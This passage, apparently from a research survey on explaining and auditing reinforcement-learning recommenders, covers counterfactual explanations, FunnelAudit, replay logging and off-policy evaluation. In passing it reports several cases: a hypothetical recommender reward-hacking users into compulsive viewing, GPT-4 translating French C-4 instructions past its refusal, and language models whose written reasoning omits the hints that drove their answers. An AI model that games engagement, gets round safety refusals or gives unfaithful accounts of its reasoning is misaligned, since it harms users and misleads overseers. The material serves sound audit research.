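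The platform can also gain from the protest. Its recommendations to niche readers improve, and if it measures success by total engagement, it counts the helpers' extra ratings as a benefit even though the helpers have no interest in the book.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign using a small language model trained to recommend books and data from Goodreads, a site where people record what they read. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the campaign included 80% of the users who mainly read the most popular books, far more than a real movement could expect to recruit. Smaller efforts to influence other people's feeds may be common. In an online survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had engaged with or avoided something for that purpose.

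A campaign of likes would have no effect on a policy whose state and reward contain only watch time. Successful campaigns also complicate an audit, because 20 mainstream readers would appear in the log to have enjoyed a niche book. Fedorova and colleagues note that bots and coordinated negative reviews similarly influence other people's recommendations.

### The regulatory capture argument

Gilbert and colleagues take the idea of people adapting to a system's inputs much further. Their argument that pruning can lead to regulatory capture, the risk they pair with it, has four steps:

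1. Designers restrict a system's inputs, so some ways of communicating with it count and others don't.
2. The system grows until it dominates its domain.
3. Its inputs become the domain's main interface, and other people have to adapt to them.
4. Public bodies redesign the domain to suit those inputs and lose authority over it.

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate this with fleets of self-driving cars that track only their distance from other vehicles, and so miss a driver's wave or a horn at a four-way stop. If one company's fleet covered a city, people who relied on those cues could find the roads harder to use. Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving company Drive.ai, suggested working with governments to ask people to be "lawful and considerate" around such cars. Gilbert and colleagues compare this to the history of jaywalking, in which pedestrians largely gave up the streets to motorists.

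As the main supplier of road services, the company would then have the power to decide what counts as good driving. It would also have power like that of the only buyer in a market, because regulators, manufacturers and city departments would have to accommodate its choice of sensors.

Gilbert and colleagues warn about what could happen but don't present a city where it has. Jaywalking is good evidence that people and laws can adapt to a dominant technology, though cars caused that adaptation without pruning any inputs. The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a government can refuse to redesign its roads or can require a company to use more sensors, provided it has the expertise to know what is missing.

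For social media, Gilbert and colleagues name reward hacking as the main risk. They imagine a recommender that optimises over a long horizon and learns to recognise when a user is about to leave, then shows them whatever will keep them there. This would raise engagement by making use compulsive.

The first three steps of the capture argument still fit feeds fairly well. Recommenders use restricted inputs, and users already change what they click to influence their recommendations. No single app controls all feeds the way one fleet might control a city's roads, but an author who finds most of her readers through one app has little choice but to adapt to it.

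The loss of public authority over roads to self-driving cars is a poor comparison for recommenders. Roads were public before the cars arrived, whereas companies have owned their feeds from the start, so public bodies had much less control to lose. The closest equivalent would be a regulator that judged a platform only by the platform's own metrics. If those metrics covered watch time but not presses of "not interested", the regulator could limit long sessions without knowing how often people had asked for something else.

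## What counts as the reason for a recommendation

A regulator who asks why the video app played a clip may want to know what the company trained the policy to maximise. A user who asks the same question may only want to know how to stop getting similar clips, so a correct answer for one can be useless to the other.

### Five answers about one clip

Suppose it is nearly midnight and the app has to choose between a clip about baking bread and a clip about football. The policy estimates that the bread clip will lead to 22 minutes of viewing in the rest of the session and the football clip to 20, so it plays the bread clip.

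That 2-minute lead is the sum of several effects. The late hour adds 5 minutes, and a baking clip the user finished yesterday adds 3. Three cooking clips she skipped this evening subtract 1 each, and football's general popularity subtracts 3. Retrieval did not return a hiking clip that the ranker would have scored at 25 minutes.

| Kind of reason | Definition | Answer for the bread clip | Who mainly needs it |
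|---|---|---|---|
| Weightiest input | The input that added most to the clip's lead | It was late | An engineer looking for a faulty signal |
| Smallest change to the history | The fewest past events whose removal would have changed the choice | She finished a baking clip yesterday | The user |
| Decisive component | The stage whose replacement, with everything else the same, would have changed the choice | Retrieval missed the hiking clip | An engineer deciding what to repair |
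| Higher expected future reward | The extra reward the policy expects later, compared with a named alternative | 21 minutes after the bread clip, 17 after the football clip | An engineer or regulator checking how the policy keeps people watching |
| Objective | The reward and horizon that the designers chose | Watch time counts for the whole session | A regulator |

All five answers are true at once. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) separates explanations centred on the user from explanations of the model. Engineers and regulators both need the second type. However, an engineer can replace a retrieval model, while a regulator is more likely to question the reward.

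The late hour has the most weight, but the user can't do much about it. Her history is more useful to her, because without yesterday's baking clip the app would have shown football. The weights are also less definite than they look here. Neural networks don't usually add up separate effects, so if the late hour matters only for people who have finished a baking clip, the auditor has to decide how to divide the weight between the hour and the clip.

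The smallest change has a more exact definition. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026), a counterfactual explanation is a set of events C from the user's history H that satisfies

$$i^{*} \notin \mathrm{Top}_K(H \setminus C)$$

Here i\* is the item the recommender originally ranked first, and Top_K is the list of K items it recommends after the events in C are removed.

The set of past events that must be removed to change a recommendation can be too large to help anyone. Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke (2026), in *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations*, re-examined LXR, a method that trains a second model to score each past event by its influence on a recommendation. They removed events in order of score until the item fell ten places. In most of their tests, they had to remove more than five events for most users, which they expect people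 would find hard to understand. Sometimes no removal was enough, as can happen with a very popular item. LXR doesn't always find the smallest set, so these results may overstate the problem. Both recommenders in the study were trained by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

Suppose a user watched a baking clip yesterday. Deleting it from a reinforcement learning recommender's state shows what the policy would do tonight with an edited record. It doesn't show what the policy would do if the user had never watched the clip, because the app might then have played different clips afterwards, leaving a different record of the evening.

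### A reason that hasn't happened yet

A supervised ranker that predicted watch time for one clip at a time would have chosen football, because the user will probably watch the football clip for 3 minutes and the bread clip for only 1. The policy's reason for playing the bread clip lies in clips that the app hasn't played yet. For clips a and b, the comparison is

$$Q_\pi(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,b) = \underbrace{r_a - r_b}_{\text{now}} + \underbrace{\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s_a')] - \mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s_b')]\big)}_{\text{later}}$$

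where r is the expected reward from the clip itself and V is again the reward still to come after it. With γ at 1, the bread clip loses 2 minutes now and gains 4 later.

If the user closes the app after the bread clip, the estimate was still the reason for the choice. One session can't show that the estimate was wrong, because it is an average. Nearly everyone could watch for about 21 more minutes, or half of users could leave at once and the other half stay for 42. An auditor would want to know which, especially if the users who stay for 42 minutes tend to regret it.

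The estimate also depends on what the app will recommend next. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines Q as the expected return from taking one action and then following the policy π. The bread clip may be valuable only because the policy usually follows it with the rest of a series. If engineers stopped the app from playing series at night, the reason for recommending the clip could disappear even though the clip and the user's tastes had not changed.

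An explanation should also specify what the action is being compared with. The *advantage*, a common measure in reinforcement learning, compares an action with the policy's average in the same state. If the policy plays the bread clip three times in four and football otherwise, the average is 21.5 minutes. The bread clip then has an advantage of 0.5 minutes, although it leads football by 2 minutes.

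Some systems have no estimate of Q or the advantage to inspect. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (2025) describes training methods that use these estimates to steer the policy. Plain REINFORCE doesn't use them, so the auditor might have to train a separate model to estimate the expected reward from each clip under the policy. Training for a system like OneRec counts only the current video, so there is no later reward to explain.

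### PolicyExplainer

Estimating future reward is much easier than explaining it to someone. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt at explaining it in *Why?* with PolicyExplainer, an interface for answering questions about a trained policy. They tested it on a taxi in a small grid, a robot that moves boxes and a simulated choice of HIV drugs, but not on a recommender.

PolicyExplainer records the action the policy takes in every state, then fits a decision tree to reproduce those actions. The tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the state's features, and each path through it gives a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action". The tree matched the policy at least 99% of the time in each evaluation.

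When a user asks "why?", the interface displays the rule that covers the current state. For "why not?", it finds the most similar state in which the policy takes the other action, then displays the rules for both states. For "when?", it displays the rules that cover the most states in which the policy takes the action.

In one case, the robot could carry two boxes but always delivered the first before picking up another. The interface showed a slightly lower expected reward for picking up the second box immediately, along with the rule that the robot picks up a box only when it isn't carrying one. The rule makes the robot's behaviour predictable, but it doesn't explain why carrying two boxes would earn less. PolicyExplainer displays expected rewards beside its explanations and builds the explanations themselves from features of the current state.

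All ten graduate students in a user study preferred the method to a text-based alternative, but this doesn't show that they understood the policy correctly. The method would be hard to apply to a video app because it needs features that people can read and a manageable number of states. For the HIV drugs, Mishra and colleagues reduced a continuous range of states to the 568 most important. The "why not?" answer also depends on how the method measures similarity. If engineers recorded watch time in seconds instead of minutes, without rescaling, a different state could become the closest and change the answer.

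### Reasons as intentions

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's reasons by the outcomes it intends. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that other action certain to produce the same outcome.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire even if he were certain that the car would burn anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect.

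In their recommender example, a user prefers either comedy or drama. The algorithm can show either genre or something addictive, and she watches if the content is addictive or matches her preference. The algorithm earns 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't, so it can do equally well by learning her taste or by always showing addictive content. If it shows addictive content, it intends her to watch, because if she were certain to watch anyway, any other choice would be just as good. If she has fallen asleep with the app running, the app records viewing, but the algorithm doesn't intend this because no recommendation could have prevented it.

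The formal condition compares the actual policy π with an alternative π̂:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\big]$$

U is the total reward. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the set of situations in which the agent intends them. On the right side of the condition, the outcomes in Y keep the values they would have had under π, although the agent follows π̂. The requirement that no smaller set of outcomes or situations satisfies the condition excludes side effects.

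The condition also works for the bread clip if we leave chance aside. If the user were certain to watch for 21 more minutes after either clip, football would be worth 3 + 21 = 24 minutes, more than the bread clip's 22, so the later viewing is an intended outcome. Fixing only the current viewing at one minute would leave football at 1 + 17 = 18, still below 22, so that minute is not the reason.

Now suppose the bread clip also makes the user stay up too late. Her tiredness is a side effect if it doesn't influence how long she watches. But if the extra minutes come from tired people continuing to scroll, the policy intends the tiredness as a means. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Everitt and colleagues' test for an instrumental goal requires the same path. A regulator may want to prevent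 the tiredness in both cases, so an audit should report harm whether or not the policy intended it.

### The objection that a policy has no intentions

A trained policy is a mathematical function with no wishes or plans in the ordinary sense. Calling its choices intentional could also shift blame to the software from the company that chose the reward.

Ward and colleagues test whether an outcome is a reason for an agent's behaviour without making claims about the agent's mental states. An observer makes the outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply the test to agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. One agent kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so collecting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places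 did change course.

This test gives the same result as the definition only if the agent finds the best policy in every changed environment and departs from its usual behaviour only when that earns more reward. A recommender trained on noisy logs won't meet that standard. A frozen policy can't respond to a guarantee that its state doesn't include. To test the bread clip, the auditor would have to retrain the policy in a simulation where later viewing was 21 minutes whatever the app played, then see whether it still chose bread. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a similar comparison to define exploited tampering.

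The change can also affect more than the outcome. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning C-4 may have changed how the model represented the request, or shifted the balance between being helpful and harmless.

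The objection is a good reason to avoid the word "intention" in an audit report. It doesn't undermine the comparison, because an auditor can still report that the policy would have played the football clip if both clips had led to the same later viewing. The auditor can test that statement, and it leaves responsibility for the reward with the people who chose it.

### Two sufficient causes

Suppose the user had finished two baking clips yesterday, each adding 3 minutes to the bread clip's lead, which is now 5 minutes. Deleting either baking clip leaves a lead of 2 minutes, but deleting both changes the choice to football. Testing events one at a time therefore misses both clips, as it did with the survey answers and early exits.

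One remedy is to look for a *contingency*, a set of other changes that leave the outcome the same but make it depend on the event being examined. If the first baking clip is removed, the app still plays the bread clip, but it would not if the second baking clip were removed too. The same holds with the two clips swapped, so both count as causes. Stages of a pipeline can also duplicate each other in this way, which matters for methods such as FunnelAudit that examine a pipeline from inside.

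The definition of intention handles duplicate future rewards without this step. For example, a trailer might earn nothing itself but lead to 5 minutes of viewing later tonight and 5 tomorrow, while its rival earns 3 minutes at once and nothing later. Either benefit alone would be enough for the trailer to beat the rival. Guaranteeing the rival one of these benefits raises its total to only 8 minutes, against the trailer's 10, while guaranteeing it both raises its total to 13. The smallest set of benefits that makes the rival at least as good therefore contains both, so both are reasons.

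There can also be more than one smallest change. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the Rashomon effect and warns that valid explanations for the same recommendation may contradict each other. A platform that shows only one explanation could choose the most flattering one.

### An item that the app didn't show

The maker of the hiking clip may ask why the user wasn't shown it. Retrieval missed the clip, so there are no input weights or expected future reward to report for it. PolicyExplainer's "why not?" method needs a state in which the policy would choose the clip, and no such state exists if retrieval never returns it.

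The counterfactual definition above has a different gap, because it only removes events from the history. The clip may be missing from the recommendations because the user has never watched anything about hiking, so the explanation has to add an event. Countless events could be added, and some, such as a search for that exact clip, would get it recommended without being informative.

The most useful answer is usually the component that dropped the clip, but this needs checking. A better retrieval model still wouldn't have got the hiking clip to the user if the ranker would have put it at 15 minutes instead of 25.

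### A signal that never reached the policy

Suppose the user pressed "not interested" on a baking clip last week, but the press never entered the recommender's state. She may have got the bread clip because the state lacked that information. A list of input weights can't include the press, and deleting it from the log wouldn't change the recommendation.

The relevant counterfactual changes the system rather than the history. The current policy has no weight for the press, so someone has to retrain it with that signal to calculate what it would have played. The answer depends on choices about the new system, such as whether the press also lowers the reward.

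There is also no limit to the signals a system lacks. We could equally say that the app played the bread clip because it had no measure of boredom, or no record that the user is allergic to wheat. A missing signal is a useful reason only if we have a standard for which signals the system should have used. One such standard is the value of information, which measures how much a signal would increase expected reward. Another would be a rule that platforms must act on "not interested", which would apply even if using that signal did not increase reward.

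Ward and colleagues' definition excludes these cases because it depends on the agent's own model of the world. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, a policy can't intend to override a request that never reached it. A platform could therefore make a harmful result "unintended" by withholding the signal from the policy, so an auditor should examine the designers' decision to withhold it as well as the policy's reasons.

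### Reasons and plausible stories

A language model can write a convincing explanation without any information about how the recommender produced the recommendation. In *Shielded RecRL*, Tiwari and Chauhan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to explain book recommendations. The recommender used matrix factorisation, which predicts tastes from patterns in who read what. Tiwari and Chauhan froze it so that training the language model couldn't affect the ranking.

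Half of the writer's reward depended on length, up to a target of 40 words, 30% on relevant keywords, and 20% on complete sentences and punctuation. The writer received the user's reading history and the book's description, with instructions to explain why she would enjoy the book. In one result, the writer told a reader that she would love a fantasy novel because she had enjoyed the magic systems in another series.

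That may be a good reason to read the novel, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the magic systems affected the ranking. If the recommender had picked the same book at random, the same explanation would have received the same reward. Tiwari and Chauhan report 22.5% more clicks than with no explanation, but they simulated the clicks with a formula that made a click more likely when the explanation was more appealing.

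Checking an explanation's facts doesn't show whether it gives the real reason for a recommendation. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders that use language models, checks what it calls faithfulness by comparing an explanation's claims with data about the item. A true statement about a book would pass this check even if it had no influence on the recommendation. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that even explanations that aren't factual can persuade users to accept recommendations. Platforms' own "why this video" notices need the same scrutiny.

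Some newer recommenders write out reasoning before they choose. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) describes one, OneRec-Think, which gives written reasons with its predictions. That seems closer to a real reason, but general tests of language models cast doubt on this. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which hidden hints influenced models' answers but were often missing from their written reasoning.

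Product advice can also depend on the order in which the options are listed, which a sensible explanation would not include. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, asked models to compare their own car recommendation with one from an online forum, presenting the pair in both orders. In 25.6% of trials, the smallest model, Llama-8B, chose the first car listed in both orders. An explanation of those choices based on price or mileage would have omitted what decided them.

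### Testing a written reason

A better test is to change the stated reason and see whether the recommendation changes. In *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*, Hou, Wang and Kang (2026) built a recommender, PROVE-REC, around this idea. A language model reads the user's history and writes short claims, such as "prefers comfort", citing the reviews that support each one. It then recommends an item using only the claims and the cited reviews.

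One check hides a cited review and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the claim. It compares this with the effect of hiding another review that the claim doesn't cite. The second check deletes a claim and measures the change in an item's lead over its strongest competitor:

$$\Delta_{\text{inf}} = M(\text{all claims}) - M(\text{all claims but one})$$

M is the lead, and the cited reviews stay in place throughout. If Δ is zero or negative, deleting the claim did not reduce the lead, so the claim fails the check.

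This check would also have trouble with two baking clips that are each sufficient on their own. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a correct claim can have little measurable effect if it repeats another. Their check also uses the item the user chose next, which makes sense in training, but an auditor would have to use the item the system recommended, even when the recommendation was poor.

PROVE-REC recommended more accurately when trained with both checks than without either one. However, better accuracy doesn't establish that its claims are faithful. A table caption in the paper also still refers to unfinished experiments.

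*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) evaluates its system, RecPIE, by two other standards. The first is whether explanations match the reasons consumers gave for their own choices. This is useful for persuading or informing a customer, but the recommender may have ranked the item for different reasons. The second is whether explanations identify the places that drove a recommendation when researchers already know which places those were. This tests faithfulness directly, but on only four cases.

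A system can also establish the reason before it writes the explanation. The system in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* first finds events in the user's history whose removal changes the recommendation. It then gives those events to a language model to describe, along with a sample of the rest of the history. The model can still add a false claim about why the events mattered, but an auditor can delete the same events and confirm that the recommendation changes.

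## Reconstructing a decision with access to the system

In a *replay*, an auditor runs a recorded request through the recommender again, either unchanged or with an edit, such as deleting an event to see whether the recommendation changes. An auditor with access to the platform's systems can do this only if engineers saved the right records when the app made its choice.

### What a replay needs

Suppose an auditor wants to replay the choice of the bread clip just before midnight. She needs six records.

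| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The request (user, time, device, page) | She has to guess the inputs. A replay at noon would lose the 5 minutes that the late hour added to the bread clip's lead. |
| The state | The replay uses a history that has changed since, and may now include the bread clip itself. |
| The policy version | She tests a newer policy, which may have learned something different. |
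| The candidate pool | Retrieval returns today's clips, so the bread clip faces different competitors. |
| The action probabilities | She can't tell whether the bread clip was the usual choice or a rare experiment. |
| The random seed | A policy that chooses partly at random may play football the second time, although nothing has changed. |

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that chose news stories for the MSN homepage, which had tens of millions of users. When the system picks a story, it saves the inputs, the story, the probability of choosing it and the ID of the policy. It adds the reward later by matching a key. The same key determines the random seed, so engineers can repeat the random draw exactly. The Decision Service is a contextual bandit, so it doesn't plan beyond the current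 choice, but reconstructing a decision by a policy with a long horizon requires the same records.

Logs often contain errors that are hard to notice. Engineers may save a pointer to a database entry instead of its value, and another process may then update the entry. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, and a typical system would log the editors' story with the probability of the story the algorithm chose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, adds that systems can lose rewards or attach them to the wrong decision. Early in the MSN project, engineers found the cause of a faulty model only once they could reproduce the system's behaviour in full.

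The auditor should therefore start with a replay that changes nothing. If it doesn't return the bread clip, at least one record is missing or wrong, and she can't trust any comparison that follows.

Even with the right seed, comparing only the clips played can mislead her. Suppose the app draws a random number between 0 and 1, plays the bread clip if the number is below 0.75, and otherwise plays football. That night it drew 0.5. Deleting yesterday's baking clip lowers the threshold to 0.55, so a replay with the same draw still plays the bread clip. The baking clip seems to have made no difference, but deleting it raised the chance of football from 25% to 45%, and she would see this by comparing the probabilities.

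### FunnelAudit and the missing film

An auditor can also change the pipeline instead of the user's history. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this and tested it on a pipeline they rebuilt from a published design. Nine retrieval models, which they call routes, each propose up to 200 items. In one version, a fusion step merges the nine lists and keeps 200 items. SASRec, a supervised ranker that uses the order of events in the user's history, then picks the final ten. No part of the pipeline uses reinforcement learning.

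Their main example is a MovieLens user whose final ten did not include *Mary Poppins*. The audit begins with an *accountability contract*, which fixes the question before anyone computes an answer. The contract specifies:

- the body asking the question, the recorded request, the film, and whether the film appeared in the top ten;
- the components that the auditor may change, called controls, and who owns each one;
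- the one alternative setting allowed for each control, which here means switching a route off;
- the stage from which the replay must restart, and the rule for deciding whether a control is responsible.

The next step is to replay every stage that a change could affect. Switching off a route changes what the fusion step receives, which changes what the ranker receives. The fusion step gives item i the score

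$$s(i) = \sum_{r} \frac{w_r}{60 + \mathrm{rank}_r(i)}$$

where the sum covers the active routes that proposed the item, w_r is the weight of route r, and rank_r(i) is the item's position on that route's list. With equal weights, a film that one route ranks 60th scores 1/120, the same as a film that two routes each rank 180th. A route can therefore push *Mary Poppins* down by adding to its competitors' scores, even if it never proposed the film. An auditor who switched off the route but reused the old fused list would miss this.

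In the original run, seven routes proposed *Mary Poppins*, the fusion step kept it, and SASRec ranked it 15th. The route under audit, SimpleX-I2I, was not among the seven. When Li and colleagues switched off only that route, the film stayed in 15th place.

They then searched for contingencies that make SimpleX-I2I decisive. The smallest one switches off UserKNN, BPR and LightGCN-I2I, three routes that had all proposed *Mary Poppins*. Without them, the film falls below the fusion cutoff, so it is still not recommended. If SimpleX-I2I is switched off too, competing films lose support, *Mary Poppins* returns to the pool, and SASRec ranks it sixth. SASRec's scores are the same throughout, so at least nine of the 14 films that originally ranked above it must have left the pool.

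In symbols, a set W of other controls is a valid contingency for control c if

$$Y(W) = Y(\varnothing) \quad\text{and}\quad Y(W \cup \{c\}) \neq Y(\varnothing)$$

Y is 1 if the film makes the top ten and 0 if it doesn't, and the brackets list the controls the auditor has changed. The degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + κ), where κ is the size of the smallest contingency. SimpleX-I2I needs three other changes to be decisive, so its degree is 1/4. A route that is decisive without other changes has a degree of 1.

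Nine routes that can each be on or off give 2⁹ = 512 configurations. FunnelAudit replays them all, then checks the contingencies from smallest to largest, so the first valid one is as small as possible. If several valid contingencies are equally small, a fixed rule determines which one it reports.

The last step is to issue a certificate that lists the contingency and the film's rank before and after the final change. It also includes links to both replays and hashes of the inputs, which are short codes for checking whether anyone has altered the data. Another auditor can then rerun the two configurations. If a control has no valid contingency, the certificate contains the outcomes of all 512.

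The *Mary Poppins* result reveals a hidden influence but isn't much use for guiding repairs. Switching off SimpleX-I2I alone doesn't help the user, and nobody would switch off three routes that had found the film to make the fourth change work.

### How much single tests miss

Li and colleagues audited 258,809 incidents from three public datasets of film ratings, beauty-product reviews and online purchases. Each incident pairs a user with an item that the user later rated highly, reviewed or bought. They ran each incident through three versions of the pipeline. One pooled everything the routes proposed, one gave each route a quota, and one used the fusion step.

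Depending on the dataset and version, 4.24% to 16.24% of incidents had at least one responsible control. Switching off one control at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the pairs made up of an incident and a control responsible for it.

Part of that gap comes from the definition of responsibility. Suppose all nine routes propose a film and any one of them would be enough to get it into the top ten. Each route becomes decisive once the other eight are off, so each is responsible to degree 1/9. Switching off one route at a time would miss all nine, though few engineers would call any one of them the reason. The average degree in the experiments ranged from 0.153 to 0.272, so many of the missed pairs were fairly remote causes. Still, an auditor who switches off one component and sees no change has learned very little about whether it mattered. Trying 128 random contingencies for each pair recovered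 71% to 94% of the responsible pairs, which may be a reasonable compromise when a full search would take too much computation.

The results are weaker for missing items, only 2.44% to 10.20% of which had a responsible control. Every item that appeared had one, because switching off all the routes removes it. The contract allowed Li and colleagues to switch routes off but not to improve them, so this audit could not show that a better retrieval model would have found the hiking clip.

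Li and colleagues also compared their results with Shapley values, a popular way to divide credit between components. A control's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which an auditor could change the controls. For missing items with at least one responsible control, the control with the highest Shapley value was responsible in only 25% to 61% of cases. The average includes changes made after the item had reappeared, and these can't explain why it was missing.

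An auditor also needs the platform's actual method of combining routes. Switching pipeline versions rarely changed whether an item appeared (0.31% to 2.39% of incidents). But when the item was missing under both versions, the responsible routes often differed. On average, 21% to 54% of the routes responsible under either version were responsible under only one.

A separately written program reproduced all 9,121,792 outcomes that Li and colleagues checked, so the calculations are probably right. They don't claim that the method works at production scale. Each extra control doubles the number of configurations, so 30 controls would require more than a billion replays for one request. The method also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same list, so it would need extending before it could audit a policy that chooses partly at random.

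### Edits to the user's history

An auditor who wants a reason that the user can act on will edit the history instead of the pipeline. Zhou and Sun (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Session-based Recommendation*, look for a small set of events that passes two tests. The events must be enough to get the item recommended without the rest of the session, and the rest of the session must not be enough without them:

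$$i^{*} \in \mathrm{Top}_K(S^{*}) \quad\text{and}\quad i^{*} \notin \mathrm{Top}_K(S \setminus S^{*})$$

S is the session, S\* is the chosen set of events and i\* is the recommended item. In the earlier case of the two baking clips, an explanation passes the second test only if it includes both.

A session of 20 events has more than a million possible subsets, so Zhou and Sun train a small policy to search for a good one. It goes through the session in order and decides whether to include each event. It earns 1 point for passing each of the two tests, plus a bonus for choosing fewer events and another for keeping the item near the top of the list. They train the policy with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but the five recommenders it explains were all trained with supervised learning.

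The results varied widely across three datasets covering baby products, beauty products and films. On the film data, the events selected for a recommender called GRU4Rec passed the first test 92% of the time and the second almost always, while those selected for another, NARM, passed the first only 13% of the time. The bonuses for length and rank did keep explanations short. For one recommender on baby products, they reduced the average explanation from 5.6 events to 2.9.

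The second test was easy to pass. With NARM on baby products, randomly chosen events passed it 98% of the time, so a high score on it is weak evidence of a good explanation. On a combined score for both tests, the method beat an older one, CRVAE, in 10 of 15 comparisons, though Zhou and Sun had to rebuild CRVAE from its published outline. For the first test, they report both 28.63% and 53.00% for the same recommender on the film data and don't explain the difference.

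An auditor can check the search's answer by running the recommender on the two edited sessions, but this doesn't show whether a smaller set exists. Newer tools search differently. According to *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026), GECE uses genetic operations to produce edited sequences, while TRACE works within a limit on the number of queries to the recommender. Such a limit would help on a platform where each replay takes a lot of compute.

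These edits change only the recommender's input. Yesterday's baking clip may also have been in the current model's training data, in which case deleting it from the input leaves part of its influence in place. ACCENT, the method used in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, accounts for this with influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would differ if certain examples had been absent from training. It searches for the fewest events whose removal would make the model recommend a named alternative, such as the football clip, instead. The estimate is approximate but takes much less computation than retraining.

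### What one replay misses

Suppose the auditor replays a decision without the baking clip, and the system recommends football instead of bread. She can't use the next logged request to find out how the rest of the evening would have gone, because its state contains the bread clip. She has to replace that clip with football and guess whether the user would have finished it, since nobody recorded a response, and then make another guess for each later clip.

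A single replay can also miss an effect. Deleting a press of "not interested" might leave the next clip the same but change the one after it. This matters most when the policy has a long horizon. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news app, a replay could show that a left-wing user received a right-wing article because of her earlier clicks, but not that the article raised the reward from later articles. To find that out, the auditor would have to train a second policy with γ at 0 and see whether it still chose the article.

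Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, go further and generate whole alternative episodes. They use these to look for recorded episodes that would probably have ended very differently under a reinforcement learning policy, so that experts can review those first. They demonstrated the method on simulated patients with sepsis. An auditor of the video app could use the same idea to find the sessions where a long horizon made the most difference. But she would need a causal model of how people respond to clips, and errors in that model would produce realistic-looking sessions that would never have happened.

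### Off-policy evaluation

An auditor who doesn't need to reconstruct individual sessions can avoid modelling users. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how much reward one policy would earn on average, using data logged under another. She could use it to estimate how much watch time the app would lose if its policy always respected "not interested", without testing that policy on anyone.

The basic method, inverse propensity weighting, uses the same ratio that YouTube used to correct its training data:

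$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

N is the number of logged choices, β is the policy that made them and π is the policy under evaluation.

Suppose the old policy played a birdwatching clip with probability 0.001 and the new one would play it with probability 0.1. Each time the clip appears in the log, its reward is multiplied by 0.1/0.001 = 100. In 10,000 logged choices, the clip appears about 10 times. If the reward is 1 for finishing a clip and half of users finish this one, the clip contributes 5 × 100/10,000 = 0.05 to the estimate, which is correct. But if 8 of the 10 users happen to finish it, the contribution is 0.08, and if only 2 do, it is 0.02. To measure this contribution as precisely as a live test of the new policy would, the auditor would need about 105 times as many choices. With only 1,000 logged choices, there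 is a 37% chance that the clip never appears.

One remedy is to cap the weights, as YouTube did in training. With a cap of 20, the birdwatching clip would contribute 0.01 on average instead of 0.05, which would be a serious error in an audit of rarely shown clips. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) describes doubly robust methods, which start with a model's predictions of the reward and use the weights to correct the model's errors. These methods reduce the noise without adding bias.

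Long horizons make the problem much worse, because the weight for a session is the product of the ratios for its clips. If ten clips each have a ratio of 2, the session has a weight of 1,024. Evaluating one clip at a time avoids this, but it leaves out how the new policy affects which states users reach later.

Some recommenders fill a page by choosing items one after another, although the reward may depend only on which items are on the page and not on their order. The probability of showing a particular set of ten items is then a sum over 3,628,800 possible orders. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie and He, 2026) calculates this sum exactly by merging partial pages that contain the same items, which leaves 1,024 combinations to consider. This requires the next item's probability to depend only on which items are already on the page.

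Weighting cannot help if the old policy never played the clip, because calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) proposes a weighting method for rankings produced without randomness, and claims that it allows reliable evaluation. But any estimate for a clip with no logged responses has to rest on assumptions about how responses to other clips carry over to it.

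### Policies that settle on a few actions

Some training methods may produce logs in which most actions are rare. *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster, 2022) compared two policy-optimisation algorithms, from the same family as REINFORCE, with deep Q-learning on tasks that included recommending 50 songs or 50 products to simulated users. During training, the policy-optimisation agents tended to favour certain actions and avoid others, while the Q-learning agent kept using a wider range.

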